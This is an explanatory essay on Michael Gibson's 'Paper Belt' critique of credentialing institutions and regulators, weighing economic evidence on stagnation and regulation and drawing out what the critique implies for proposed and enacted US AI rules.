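# Michael Gibson's "Paper Belt" argument about regulators, experts and AI policy

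## What the "Paper Belt" is and where the idea comes from

The "Paper Belt" is a name for the American East Coast institutions whose power rests on issuing and certifying documents: government, finance, the media and universities. It plays on "Rust Belt", the name for the parts of the Midwest that lost their heavy industry. Michael Gibson, an American venture capitalist, used the phrase in the title of his 2022 book *Paper Belt on Fire*, which is half memoir and half manifesto. He thinks these institutions do their jobs worse than they once did, and that people should either reform them or build something else. The idea bears on AI policy because the Paper Belt includes regulators.

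### Gibson, the Thiel Fellowship and the 1517 Fund

Gibson dropped out of a philosophy doctorate at Oxford and became a journalist. He met the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, through the Seasteading Institute, a group that promotes self-governing settlements at sea. Thiel hired him to help teach a course at Stanford Law School. But in a 2025 podcast interview, Something Ventured's *Transcript of 1517 Fund with Danielle Strachman and Michael Gibson*, Gibson says that on his first day, September 27, 2010, he was in a car with Thiel, working out the details of an "anti Rhodes scholarship" that Thiel was about to announce on stage.

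This became the Thiel Fellowship, which gave $100,000 each to about twenty people a year. Applicants had to be 19 or younger, and recipients had to be out of school when they took the money. The grant is now $250,000 and the age limit is 22. Danielle Strachman, who had helped found a charter school in San Diego and then run it, joined soon afterwards to bring some order to the programme.

In 2015 the two of them left to start the 1517 Fund, which invests venture capital mostly in founders without a college degree. Strachman says they became investors themselves because established investors would hardly agree to meet the young people she and Gibson sent them.

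The fund is named after the year of Martin Luther's 95 theses, a choice that anticipates much of the later argument. Luther objected to the Church's sale of indulgences, documents that promised relief from punishment for sin. 1517 Fund's website, *We back founders*, likens them to diplomas, saying that universities also sell "pieces of paper" and tell students that nobody will take them seriously without one. On October 31, 2017, the 500th anniversary, Gibson nailed his own theses against formal education to the doors of administration buildings at leading colleges. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Paper Belt on Fire*, the printer had misunderstood the order and produced seven-foot scrolls.

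### Srinivasan's talk

The phrase "Paper Belt" goes back to *Silicon Valley’s Ultimate Exit* (2013), a talk by Balaji Srinivasan, the founder of a genetic-testing company. He gave it at Startup School, an event run by the startup investor Y Combinator, according to The Seasteading Institute's *Balaji Srinivasan on Silicon Valley’s Ultimate Exit*. In the talk, he asked whether the United States had become "the Microsoft of nations", an ageing supplier whose product everyone still has to buy.

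Srinivasan took his framework from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman's book on how people respond when a firm or a state declines. They can use voice, which means trying to change the institution from within, or exit, which means leaving it to use or build an alternative. A citizen uses voice by voting and exit by emigrating. Srinivasan's father left India because, in Srinivasan's view, his vote could not have repaired the country's economy in his lifetime.

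Srinivasan argued that exit strengthens voice rather than replacing it, because a majority pays more attention to a complaint once people start leaving over it, and because incumbents copy rivals that succeed. Larry Page and Sergey Brin would not have changed Microsoft as its employees number 26,000 and 26,001, but by founding Google they gave it something to imitate.

Srinivasan cast the Paper Belt as the incumbent. He said its four cities had run the country after the war and that Silicon Valley was now taking over their industries. Los Angeles was losing ground to streaming and file sharing, New York to online advertising and e-books, and Boston to online courses. He used "DC" as shorthand for government regulation in general, including state and local rules, and listed Uber, Airbnb and Bitcoin among its challengers. The "ultimate exit" of his title meant building an "opt-in society, ultimately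 outside the US, run by technology". He closed by urging his audience to build anything that makes leaving easier, even apps that help people move between cities.

Gibson gives Srinivasan partial credit. Asked about the phrase in a March 2023 interview, Frontlines' *Navigating SVB's Collapse*, he named Srinivasan as a friend and dated the idea to 2012 or 2013, when both were watching the rise of Bitcoin. He said "we thought" that the Paper Belt would go the way of the Rust Belt, but did not say who coined the term. In the talk, Srinivasan spoke of "what I call the Paper Belt". Gibson usually defines the term in a short biography that does not mention Srinivasan, and some readers have taken the term to be Gibson's own.

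### Two lists

The two men do not mean quite the same thing by it.

| Place | Srinivasan's list | Gibson's list |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Laws and regulations | Money, visas and laws |
| Boston | Higher education | Diplomas from Harvard and MIT |
| New York | Advertising, books, Wall Street, newspapers | Media |
| Los Angeles | Film and music | Not included |
| Delaware | Not included | Incorporation of companies |

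Both versions are in circulation, according to Wash Park Prophet's *The Paper Belt* (2022), a blog post on the term. They differ in what they mean by paper as well as in geography. Srinivasan was listing industries that Silicon Valley competes with, and paper was the material they had worked in. On his slide, the "paper" of Los Angeles was a screenplay, which nobody has to certify. Most of what Gibson lists, such as a banknote, a visa, a certificate of incorporation or a degree, has force only because of who issued it. Delaware, the legal home of a great many American companies, therefore fits Gibson's list but not Srinivasan's. New York's media fits Gibson's idea least well, since no office makes a newspaper official.

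Gibson has described the Paper Belt in nearly the same words for years. The podcast Going Deep with Aaron quoted the description from his profile around the start of 2017, and the same sentences appear in his official biography in OODA Loop's *Michael Gibson Wants to Light the Paper Belt on Fire*, from February 2023. The passage is also in chapter 8 of his book, although New York is missing from it as quoted in the economist Arnold Kling's 2022 review for Econlib. In every version, Gibson predicts that the Paper Belt will come to stand for decline "in the next ten years". Because he used the same phrase in 2017 and 2023, the forecast has no fixed date by which to check it.

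### Why paper matters

In the Frontlines interview, Gibson said that Paper Belt institutions each depend on people inside them, "the so called experts", to confirm that a document is genuine and to vouch that what it stands for has value. Harvard, for example, can confirm that a diploma is not a forgery, and it also vouches that the diploma means something. If the public stops believing the experts, even a genuine document loses its worth.

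His other example, then five days old, was Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had bought long-dated bonds paying about 2%, and their market price fell when interest rates rose. Because it had declared that it would hold the bonds until they matured, it could keep reporting them at the old value. Gibson described this as the Federal Reserve "authenticating that fake value". That description is a little loose, since the Fed supervised the bank but a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rule. Still, the case shows what he has in mind, because the people whose job was to check the figure on paper accepted it until depositors no longer did.

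According to the organisers' summary in OODA Loop's *Backing the Mavericks and Mad Scientists the Nation Needs Now*, Gibson argued at a 2023 conference that trust in the institutions that issue these documents is falling while the price of the documents rises, with American college tuition as the standard example. He attributed the institutions' decline to corruption or incompetence.

A product that people trust less should normally get cheaper, and Gibson's view of what a degree is partly explains why college hasn't. He set out this view on a City Journal podcast (2022). Like the economist Bryan Caplan, he thinks employers pay graduates more largely because a degree signals intelligence and the willingness to finish a long task, and much less because college taught them useful skills. His main evidence is what economists call the sheepskin effect. If skills explained the higher pay, each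 year of study should add about as much as the one before. Gibson says that finishing the final year adds three times as much as the other three years combined. He imagines a student who is hit by a car on the way to the last exam and never graduates. That student would earn much less than a graduate with the same knowledge.

The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten adds that employers cannot tell a gifted student who skips college on principle from the far larger number of people who could not get in, could not pay or did not finish, so they assume the worst. Everyone able to get the degree therefore has a reason to get it, whatever they think of the teaching, and universities can keep raising the price.

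But this explanation also weakens the claim about trust. Employers who pay such a premium for the final year still rely on the diploma to sort applicants. People may well think less of universities than they used to, but the Paper Belt would fall in the way Gibson predicts only if people refused to act on the documents universities issue.

### What Gibson takes from Bitcoin

The Paper Belt passage appears in Chapter 8 of the book, "The Nakamoto Consensus". Satoshi Nakamoto is the pseudonym of Bitcoin's creator, who published a short paper in 2008 describing a form of electronic money that needs no bank. Nakamoto wrote that online payments had come to depend on financial institutions as trusted third parties. Bitcoin replaces them with thousands of computers that keep copies of one record of payments. Adding to that record takes a large amount of computation. When copies differ, the computers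 accept the longest chain of entries, the one with the most computation behind it. A forger would need more computing power than all the honest participants combined, so users can rely on the record without trusting any person or office to keep it.

According to the organisers' summary in OODA Loop, Nakamoto's analysis inspired Gibson while he was writing. It led him to see both banks and universities as issuers whose main service is to authenticate, and to ask whether decentralised technology could do this instead. Gibson extended the analysis to universities from Nakamoto's original subject, payments.

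The extension works for only the first of the two jobs that Gibson gives to experts. Bitcoin does that job very well, because its record settles who holds which coin. But it can't settle questions about things outside the record, such as whether a graduate can design a bridge or a drug is safe, so somebody has to check those.

Gibson seems to accept this, at least for education. He suggested to City Journal that degrees be replaced by a "network of authentication", in which one employer's recommendation leads to the next job. His model was GitHub, a website where programmers post their code and others judge it. He said companies hire people from there on reputation, sometimes without knowing their real names. So he still wants others to vouch for workers, but he wants this to come from many people who have seen their work rather than, as today, from one institution that grants a degree.

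### The book's claims and its main target

Econlib's review reports four claims from the book's prologue:

1. Science, know-how and wisdom are the source of almost everything good, including higher living standards and longer lives.
2. Progress in all three has been flat since about 1971. (This is a strong form of the Great Stagnation thesis, which usually makes an exception for computing.)
3. The failure of American education, from the first years of school up to Harvard, is "a case in point".
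4. The fate of civilisation depends on "replacing or reforming" institutions that have become unreliable and corrupt, among them the local public school and the entire Ivy League.

The last claim includes both of Srinivasan's options, since reform is voice and replacement is exit. Gibson has spent most of his career on exit. He told Frontlines that he sees the 1517 Fund as an alternative path in education that happens to be a venture fund.

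All the institutions that these claims name are schools and universities. The university is the book's main target, as its subtitle, *How Renegade Investors Sparked a Revolt Against the University*, makes clear. According to the publisher's description, Gibson and Strachman started a fund to "short the higher education bubble", that is, to bet that the value of a degree would fall. Regulators are one part of a wider class, and they come up through the "laws" that Washington prints and in passing examples. Gibson complained to Frontlines, when explaining the Paper Belt, that the Food and Drug Administration had at first kept people from testing for COVID and that the Centers for Disease Control had reversed itself on masks. But he allowed that most of these institutions were good "for the most part", while failing more and more at their stated missions.

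An argument about diplomas does not carry over to regulators unchanged, because exit works differently. A student can turn down a degree and show an employer something else, but a drug company cannot sell a drug in America without the FDA's approval. To leave a regulator behind, a company has to move to another country, or someone has to create a new jurisdiction. Gibson knows the second route well, having served on the board of the Seasteading Institute. Astral Codex Ten reports that his first enthusiasm was for charter cities, districts where a government lets different rules apply. Thiel put him to work on the Fellowship instead.

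## Gibson's argument that regulators and experts slow innovation

Gibson makes his case in pieces, across the book, some articles and many interviews. Put together, it has five steps:

1. Progress has been slow since about 1971 nearly everywhere except computing and communications, which are hard to regulate.
2. Innovation is fragile. No country stays at the technological frontier for long, because established groups either suppress newcomers or live off them.
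3. All institutions age in this way. A company that ages badly goes out of business, but a public agency carries on.
4. The experts who hand out research money favour older scientists with prestigious careers.
5. Reform from within is slow, so the remedy is exit: new cities with their own rules, new funds, and careers that need no degree.

The third step in Gibson's argument concerns how government agencies decay. In Narratives' *Governance, Modernity, and the West with Michael Gibson* (2021), a podcast interview, he uses NASA as his example. The space race drew first-rate engineers and pilots, but he thinks that by the mid-1970s people at NASA were acting to please the chain of command. He would expect a new, well-funded agency to be competent for about ten years and then decay as companies do. But no competitor would replace it, so it would live on as a "zombie".

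Gibson said he was inclined to look to regulation first for the cause, but he allowed that this was "debatable". A year earlier he had been less careful, telling City Journal that "the cultured class in charge of our institutions is to blame".

### Has progress stalled, and why?

Gibson often begins with the great-grandmother who raised his mother. She was born in the late nineteenth century, before radio and aeroplanes, and by the time she died in 1980 she had seen a man on the moon. He told City Journal in 2022 that life expectancy rose from about 45 in 1900 to 73 in 1980, and that Americans have gained only three or four years since the early 1970s. The last figure is too low, since American life expectancy rose by nearly eight years between 1970 and 2019, from about 71 to about 79. That is still only about half the earlier pace, though much of the earlier gain came from a one-time fall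 in deaths among infants and children.

Productivity figures are better evidence than anecdotes. The usual measure, total factor productivity, tracks how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Gibson says it climbed steadily until about 1970 and has grown much more slowly since. The economist William Nordhaus's *Retrospective on the 1970s Productivity Slowdown* found that the slowdown was still evident after three decades of scrutiny and data revisions. So the first step of Gibson's argument holds, if "stalled" means "slowed". It's less clear that computing should count as an exception. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, questions whether we should expect every field to advance at once, and computing may simply be the current frontier.

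The cause of the slowdown is much less settled, and two explanations do not depend on regulation. Nordhaus found that the slowdown was concentrated in the industries that used the most energy, which the oil shocks of the 1970s hit hardest. According to a 2024 summary in City Journal, the economist Tyler Cowen, who popularised the term "Great Stagnation", argues that earlier generations had already picked the "low-hanging fruit".

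Someone defending Gibson could reply that regulators made the energy shock worse by stopping nuclear power, as a Discourse Magazine newsletter argues. By 1973, nearly 200 American nuclear plants were at some stage from permitting to operation. The National Environmental Policy Act, which became law in 1970, had by then imposed new reviews on large projects, and a 1971 court ruling, Calvert Cliffs, applied it strictly to nuclear licences. These dates fit Gibson's very well. But demand for electricity also grew more slowly after 1973, and borrowing became expensive, so utilities had other reasons to cancel plants. Most American oil also went into vehicles, heating and industry, where a reactor could not easily have replaced it.

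Gibson's other evidence on causes is a pattern in prices. He told Narratives that things that have become more expensive, such as health care and college, tend to be heavily regulated or subsidised, while things that have become cheaper are those government leaves alone. This is true of many products, but the economist William Baumol gave a different explanation in the 1960s. When factories become more productive, wages rise everywhere, which raises the price of work that takes as many hours as it ever did. Gibson says a poetry seminar costs four or five times what it did in the late 1970s but is not four times as profound. Baumol's explanation fits this example at least as well, because the seminar still takes as much of the professor's time.

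### Cardwell's Law and the fragile plant

Cardwell's Law is the observation that leadership in innovation moves from country to country: Italy in the early Renaissance, then Spain and Holland, then Britain and Germany, then the United States. According to Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, Gibson and Thiel explain this pattern by arguing that innovation is rare and happens only in the gaps between power structures.

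The book's two main examples of such cracks are Hong Kong under John Cowperthwaite and the American frontier. Cowperthwaite, the British official who ran Hong Kong's finances in the 1960s, refused to collect economic statistics because he thought they would help people meddle. Settlers on the frontier were freer, and people who stayed in the east benefited too, since institutions could not squeeze them too hard when they could leave.

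Economists have made serious versions of this argument. Joel Mokyr, who named Cardwell's Law, also blames vested interests that resist new technology, and thinks competition between states is the main protection against them. Mancur Olson, whom Gibson cites, argued in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* that interest groups accumulate in stable countries and block new entrants. Defeat in the Second World War removed those groups in Germany and Japan, and both economies then grew very fast until about 1970.

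Still, the examples are weaker than the theory. Germany and Japan were also rebuilding, and could copy American technology instead of inventing their own. Hong Kong grew rich mostly by manufacturing and trading things that others had invented. Its government was active too, owning nearly all the land and housing a large part of the population in public flats.

The dates are a problem for Gibson's argument about the frontier. He places the great age of American progress between the Civil War and 1973, but the US Census Bureau declared the frontier closed in 1890, so most of that age came afterward. It also included the New Deal, when the federal government began setting air fares and supervising much of finance.

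Gibson overstates what happened in China. He told Narratives that an emperor around 1500 banned all new technology and that progress in Asia then stopped. The Ming court ended its great ocean voyages and restricted private sea trade, but it did not ban new technology in general. His contrast with Europe is more solid, since an inventor rejected by one king there could try another.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

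Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and colleagues make the most direct challenge to Gibson's explanation in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They start from the identity that growth equals the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. To count researchers, they divide spending on research by the wage of highly skilled workers, so that higher salaries are not counted as more research. They then divide growth by that count to get research productivity.

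Computer chips are the clearest case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or roughly 35% growth a year. Keeping up that pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, so each researcher contributed about one-eighteenth as much, a fall of nearly 7% a year. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has not risen at all, and research productivity has halved about every 13 years. The paper also reports declines in research productivity for crop yields and new drugs.

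This is a problem for Gibson's argument. Chip companies need permits for their factories, but they don't need an agency's approval to sell a new chip. The field has about as few approval rules as any in advanced manufacturing, and competing private companies pay for most of the research. If regulators were the main reason new ideas had become harder to find, research productivity should have held up in chips. Instead, it fell faster than in the economy as a whole, where the decline was also under way decades before 1971.

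The chip case is still compatible with part of Gibson's argument. Chips kept improving at the old rate because firms expected to profit from paying for 18 times the research. Ideas may get harder to find in every field, with progress continuing only where companies are free to put in more effort. Regulation would then help to explain why nuclear power stalled and chips did not, but not why ideas became harder to find. This claim is narrower than Gibson's, and it fits the evidence better.

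Benjamin Jones, another economist, offers a reason for the rising cost. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he argues that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People respond by studying for longer, specialising more narrowly and working in bigger teams, and all three trends appear in his data on American inventors. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), he found that Nobel laureates and famous inventors began producing major ideas about eight years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at its start, and did not make up for it by staying productive longer.

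In a 2023 conference talk, Gibson praised Jones's research on how the window for creative work has shrunk and said that it informs the 1517 Fund's strategy, according to the organisers' summary in OODA Loop. Jones attributes the long years of training mainly to there being more to learn, but Gibson thinks that universities make them longer than necessary. He told City Journal in 2022 that students must learn Newton before Einstein and so reach the frontier at 32 or 33, but that they could instead start with an unsolved problem and learn what it requires.

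Some of Jones's evidence supports Gibson. In *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (2011), Jones and Bruce Weinberg found that physicists did their prize-winning work unusually young in the 1920s and 1930s, when quantum mechanics had made much of the older knowledge less useful. People entering a new field have less to learn. That would help to explain why some of Gibson's best-known successes came in fields like cryptocurrency, where nobody had twenty years' experience in 2013, but it gives much less reason to expect a 20-year-old to cure cancer.

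### Who gets the research money

In a passage from his book that Econlib quotes, Gibson writes that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, gives just 2% of its money to scientists younger than 35. He calls this "completely backward" if people are most creative in their twenties and thirties.

The figure is roughly right as a description. Ronald Daniels, then president of Johns Hopkins University, reported in *A Generation at Risk* (2015) that the share of scientists leading a major NIH grant who were 36 or younger fell steeply, from 18% in 1983 to 3% in 2010. His numbers count people rather than dollars, and they stop well before Gibson's book.

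Gibson is less precise about the figure in conversation. In The Investor's Podcast's *Thiel Fellowship & Startup Investing* (2023), he put the average age of grant recipients at 38 or 39. Two years later, in *The 1517 Rebellion*, he told Jim O'Shaughnessy that scientists might have to wait until 40 for their first grant. These figures are hard to reconcile, since recipients overall should be at least as old on average as first-time recipients. The later figure is closer to the data Daniels reports, in which researchers with medical degrees were over 45 on average when they won their first major NIH grant in 2013, up from under 38 in 1980.

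None of this shows why it happened. Reviewers may well prefer a long CV, as Gibson says, but scientists also finish their training later than they used to, and the scientific workforce has aged. To separate bias from these trends, one would have to compare young and old applicants with equally good proposals. If Jones is right that important work now comes later in life, even a fair system would fund fewer 30-year-olds than in 1980, though perhaps not this few. Since about 2009, the NIH has given special consideration to applicants early in their careers.

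### Where the rules do slow things down

Gibson's argument is stronger for construction. *San Francisco's Slow-Motion Suicide* (Gibson, 2019) describes a developer who spent five years and hundreds of thousands of dollars showing that a housing project would not shade a playground or harm the historic character of a laundromat. Over a decade, the Bay Area added 722,000 jobs but only 106,000 homes. Gibson told City Journal in 2020 about a man who began trying to build four homes in 1978 and got approval about forty years and $2 million later.

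Alexander adds two examples of his own. New York abandoned an airport rail link after eight years of planning, by which point its price had reached $2.4 billion. Building houses in San Francisco takes 87 permits, two to three years and $500,000 in permission costs.

Gibson argues that expensive housing holds back invention. Hewlett-Packard, Apple and Google all began in garages, and a founder can't do that if the garage costs a million dollars. The Bay Area's share of his fund's investments fell from about 80% in 2015 to half in 2018, and he concluded that San Francisco was past its prime. That forecast now looks wrong, since OpenAI and Anthropic both grew in the city under much the same planning rules. High rents clearly hurt poorer residents and artists, but they did not stop a well-funded software industry from growing.

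Systematic studies, as well as anecdotes about permits, support part of Gibson's argument. *Infrastructure Costs* (2023), by Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow, found that US spending on each new mile of interstate highway more than tripled, after inflation, between the 1960s and the 1980s. Wages and materials explained little of the rise. Higher incomes and home prices accounted statistically for about half. Brooks and Liscow also found suggestive evidence that citizens had gained more power to challenge projects, partly through environmental review and lawsuits. The timing fits Gibson's argument, but his focus on regulators and experts fits less well, because many of the people who slowed the roads were local residents with lawyers.

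Some of the best evidence on approval rules comes from medical devices. Parker Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* (2023) compared types of device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had moved into a less demanding category with devices whose rules had not changed. Lighter rules led to more and better new technology, especially from small and inexperienced firms, and serious injuries and deaths did not measurably increase. This is close to what Gibson would predict. But the FDA chose which devices to move, and presumably chose ones it already thought fairly safe, so the result can't be generalized to every product it oversees.

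Gibson's most frequent example is the pandemic. He told Narratives that the FDA at first allowed only one COVID test, which turned out to be bad. According to Meigs (2022), when the agency began to consider other tests, it made laboratories mail in their data on CD-ROMs, which is hard to defend as caution. But Niskanen Center's *Incapacitated* attributes the American failures to weak state capacity, or the government's poor ability to carry out its work, and counts the vaccines among the government's successes. An agency that can't receive files online may need better computers and staff more than it needs fewer powers.

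Gibson himself sometimes treats weak government as a problem. He told City Journal that San Francisco's screeching trains were a sign of "lack of state capacity". His 2019 article recommends a land-value tax, a "strong government housing policy" and less power for the planning commission.

### Exit, and whom it helps

Gibson's preferred form of exit from existing governments is the charter city. He told Narratives that a charter city's particular rules would matter less than the competition it created, because older governments would have to improve to keep their residents. He admitted that it is difficult to put competitive pressure on services that seem to require a monopoly, such as law enforcement, and said "It's hard to say" how it could be done.

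Charter cities still depend on the state that exempts them from its rules, and experience so far is discouraging. The best-known one, Próspera, opened in Honduras under a special law. The Honduran Congress repealed the law in 2022, and the country's Supreme Court ruled it unconstitutional in 2024.

Gibson has far more results to point to in education. Alexander accepts that gifted people can succeed without college but asks what follows for everyone else. The Fellowship went to a few of the brightest young people in the country. An average student who drops out gets neither the money nor the signal that Thiel chose them. Alexander thinks Gibson could fairly argue that if a founder does not need a degree, a middle manager probably doesn't either. But he sees no way for ordinary students to skip college individually while employers still treat a missing degree as a bad sign. Alexander writes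 that until Gibson has an answer, his attacks on education feel like "potshots".

Gibson has heard this objection from others, and told City Journal in 2022 that people compare his work to the NBA or the Olympics and say it is "not for the average American". In reply, he pointed to his network of recommendations and to Switzerland, where he said about 70% of teenagers take part in apprenticeships, in fields from retail to banking. Apprenticeships are a much better answer for the average student than a fellowship, but an odd one for an opponent of official credentials, because Swiss apprentices work towards a federally recognised diploma. Gibson said he did not know how involved the government was.

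### What the fund's record proves

Kling wrote in his Econlib review that without the memoir of Gibson's achievements, the manifesto "might seem deluded and grandiose". The argument's credibility therefore depends a good deal on those achievements.

By Alexander's count, the Fellowship had supported perhaps 200 to 250 people in about twelve years, and at least eight had founded companies worth more than a billion dollars. These founders include Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Dylan Field, who co-founded the design-software company Figma. In his 2022 and 2023 interviews, Gibson cited Adobe's $20 billion purchase of Figma, but the deal collapsed in December 2023, when British and European competition regulators opposed it. Figma went public in 2025 instead, at about the value Adobe had offered.

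The record lacks a comparison between fellows and similar people without fellowships, such as applicants who narrowly missed one. Buterin might have done much the same without the fellowship, since he had drafted his plan for Ethereum five days before he had lunch with Gibson's team and became a fellow months later. Young founders are also not typical. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2020), by Pierre Azoulay, Benjamin Jones and colleagues, found that the founders of America's fastest-growing new companies were 45 on average when they started. Gibson concedes the general point to The Investor's Podcast, saying that most investors look at the middle of the age distribution and that his fund does well by looking at the young end, where it has little competition. That is a good investment strategy, and it works because successful young founders are rare.

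The fund's profits came largely from one company, Luminar, which made lidar, a sensor that uses lasers to detect a car's surroundings. Its founder, Austin Russell, received a Thiel Fellowship in 2013, and the company went public in December 2020, valued at about $3 billion. Alexander reports that 1517 made $200 million on Luminar. Gibson said in 2022 that the fund had returned $200 million to its investors in total, so if both figures are right, nearly all of that came from Luminar.

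In June 2023 Gibson was still "bullish" and thought Luminar was years ahead of its competitors, though he warned that its revenue would have to pick up by 2024 or 2025. Revenue did not pick up enough. Russell resigned as chief executive in May 2025 after an ethics inquiry, Volvo, the main customer, ended its contract that autumn, and Luminar filed for bankruptcy in December. Most start-ups fail whoever runs them, and the fund's gain was real. That gain shows that Gibson and Strachman spotted a talented teenager before other investors did, but it is weak evidence that the company was sound.

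Even a perfect record could show only that a degree is a poor test of who will build a good company, not that nobody needs to check what the company builds. Gibson's own account of Luminar illustrates the difference. When Russell first turned up with his plans for high-powered lasers, Gibson and his colleagues could not tell whether he was brilliant or crazy. They asked physicists they knew from Stanford to interview him, rather than asking him for a diploma.

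## What Gibson has said about AI, and what his argument implies for AI rules

Gibson has said little about the dangers of AI, and he appears to have taken no public position on any AI law. He came closest in the 2023 conference talk that OODA Loop summarised, where he acknowledged that advanced technologies carry risks but was less worried about a "Skynet-like scenario" than about responsible use and accountability. (Skynet is the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.) He may have meant accountability within the industry, since the organisers' takeaways mention leadership and "collective commitment" among technologists but no regulator.

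The same summary lists "Specialized computing over general AI" as a contrarian view. The notes around it concern chips and quantum computers, so Gibson was probably talking about promising research rather than which kind of AI is safer. His fund, 1517, joined a $51.6 million funding round for Positron, which makes specialised hardware for running AI models, according to F4's *1517 Fund Activity*, a page from an investor tracker.

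Gibson is more specific about self-driving cars. In June 2023 he told The Investor's Podcast that he wished Elon Musk had not called Tesla's driving software "full self-driving", because there were reports nearly every week of accidents in which drivers had trusted it when they shouldn't have. Gibson had a stake in this, since Luminar, his fund's most profitable investment, sold laser sensors, which Tesla had chosen not to use. But his complaint was sound. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had accused Tesla of deceptive marketing in 2022, partly over that name, and a judge agreed in December 2025. His forecast was less sound. He thought robotaxis would take another ten years or so, although Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix.

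AI is missing from some places where one might expect it. In March 2023, the week OpenAI released GPT-4, the host of Frontlines asked Gibson for his vision of the next five or ten years, and he talked about fusion, nuclear waste, desalination, irrigation, cancer and mental illness. The chapter list of a November 2025 interview, Startups Decoded's *S2E9* (2025), covers investing, education and creativity, but not AI rules.

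In *Some Ideas Can't Wait. Accelerate Now*, an episode of The Sure Shot Entrepreneur podcast probably from 2026, Gibson called himself "a radical libertarian anarchist type" while praising a law firm that fights rent control and the seizure of private property. Someone with that outlook would probably dislike most new AI rules. But Gibson has also complained about a misleading safety claim, so his outlook isn't enough to predict his view of any particular law.

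Readers therefore have to infer what Gibson's argument implies for AI rules. If the Paper Belt's power comes from issuing documents, the natural questions about a rule are who issues the permission or certificate, who can afford it, and what it proves. The answers differ considerably between approval rules, which forbid something until an authority permits it, and disclosure rules, which let a developer proceed but require it to publish safety plans or report incidents.

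### Amodei's plan and the power to block training

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading frontier developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined legislation that would make frontier developers assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block training it judged too risky, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

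This is looser than a standard approval rule. When the government only has the power to block work, the work can go ahead if officials do nothing, whereas a builder who needs a permit has to wait for one. American merger law already works roughly this way. Companies notify the government of a large merger and can usually complete it after 30 days unless officials ask for more information. Gibson's worst examples of delay, such as the man who spent forty years getting approval for four homes, come from permits.

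The waiting period could still slow a company down. If the company produced one much stronger model a year, waiting 60 to 90 days would take up 16% to 25% of the year. With two such models, the waits would take up a third to a half. Staff could do other work in the meantime, so the real delay would be shorter.

Government officials would give the permission, or at least decide not to block a training run, and Gibson's objection to experts applies to them. He told The Sure Shot Entrepreneur that "high status prestigious people" slow progress because they dominate the understanding of a field and won't back a 22-year-old with a different idea about fusion. He thinks he and Strachman have an advantage because they are not experts and so aren't committed to any theory. Officials who judge training runs would need some theory of what makes a model dangerous, and they might hold on to it after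 the evidence had changed. But Gibson's bad bets lose his investors' money, while an official who wrongly allows a training run may expose people to harm they never agreed to risk.

If Gibson is right that new agencies work well for about ten years and then decline, an AI regulator would be at its best during the years that concern Amodei. His argument therefore supports giving such an agency an expiry date more clearly than it supports never creating one.

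Katherine Mangu-Ward, the libertarian editor of *Reason*, reaches a firmer conclusion about AI regulation. In her essay for the magazine, *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI* (2024), she argued against proposals in Congress for a new AI agency and for licences. She wrote it soon after OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him. She did not know whether AI would bring a four-hour working week or "fire our nukes", and was sure that nobody else knew either. If the best-informed people in the field disagreed so deeply, she saw no reason to expect politicians to do better.

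Gibson's argument is about how institutions decay, while Mangu-Ward's is about ignorance and would apply even to a new agency full of able people. Her argument is a good reason to doubt that officials in 2024 could have written sensible licence conditions. It is a weaker reason to leave AI alone, because if nobody knows whether a technology could start a nuclear war, finding out is worth some delay. Her essay also predates the state disclosure laws, which require much less foresight from legislators.

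The cost of Amodei's plan would fall on companies that can already afford to train the most capable models. For them, evaluators and paperwork would be a minor expense next to the computing. The founders Gibson backs would need permission only if they set out to build a frontier model. The plan could still affect his fund. Deep Tech Week's *1517 Ventures* lists Lambda Labs among its notable investments, and F4 reports that Lambda, which supplies computing for AI, has reached a valuation of $5.9 billion. Such a supplier would lose business if the government blocked its customers' training runs.

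Exit may also be easier for an AI developer than for a drug company. A rule about training applies where the training happens, so a developer could train a model abroad and sell it in the United States, unless the law also covered sales. In 2023 a fictional company called Del Complex advertised a barge at sea, also fictional, with 10,000 AI chips for training models beyond the reach of regulators, as OODA Loop notes. The idea would have been familiar to Gibson, who had volunteered for the Seasteading Institute.

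Officials would have to give permission before the model existed. They could confirm that the company had tested its earlier models and planned its precautions, but they could only predict whether the new model would be safe, and their approval would not make that prediction more accurate. From Gibson's point of view, the danger is that the public would take the government's lack of objection as a guarantee of safety.

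### What the state laws ask for

California, New York and Illinois have each chosen to regulate AI through disclosure. The Paypers, a trade publication, compared the three laws in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Law | In force | Main duties for large frontier developers |
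|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The New York law is the clearest example of a rule whose costs fall on large companies. It applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. For a company right at the threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, or less than it takes in over eighteen hours. In the 72 hours it has to report an incident, it takes in about $4 million. Such a company can easily afford to comply, and if anything the fine looks too small to deter it.

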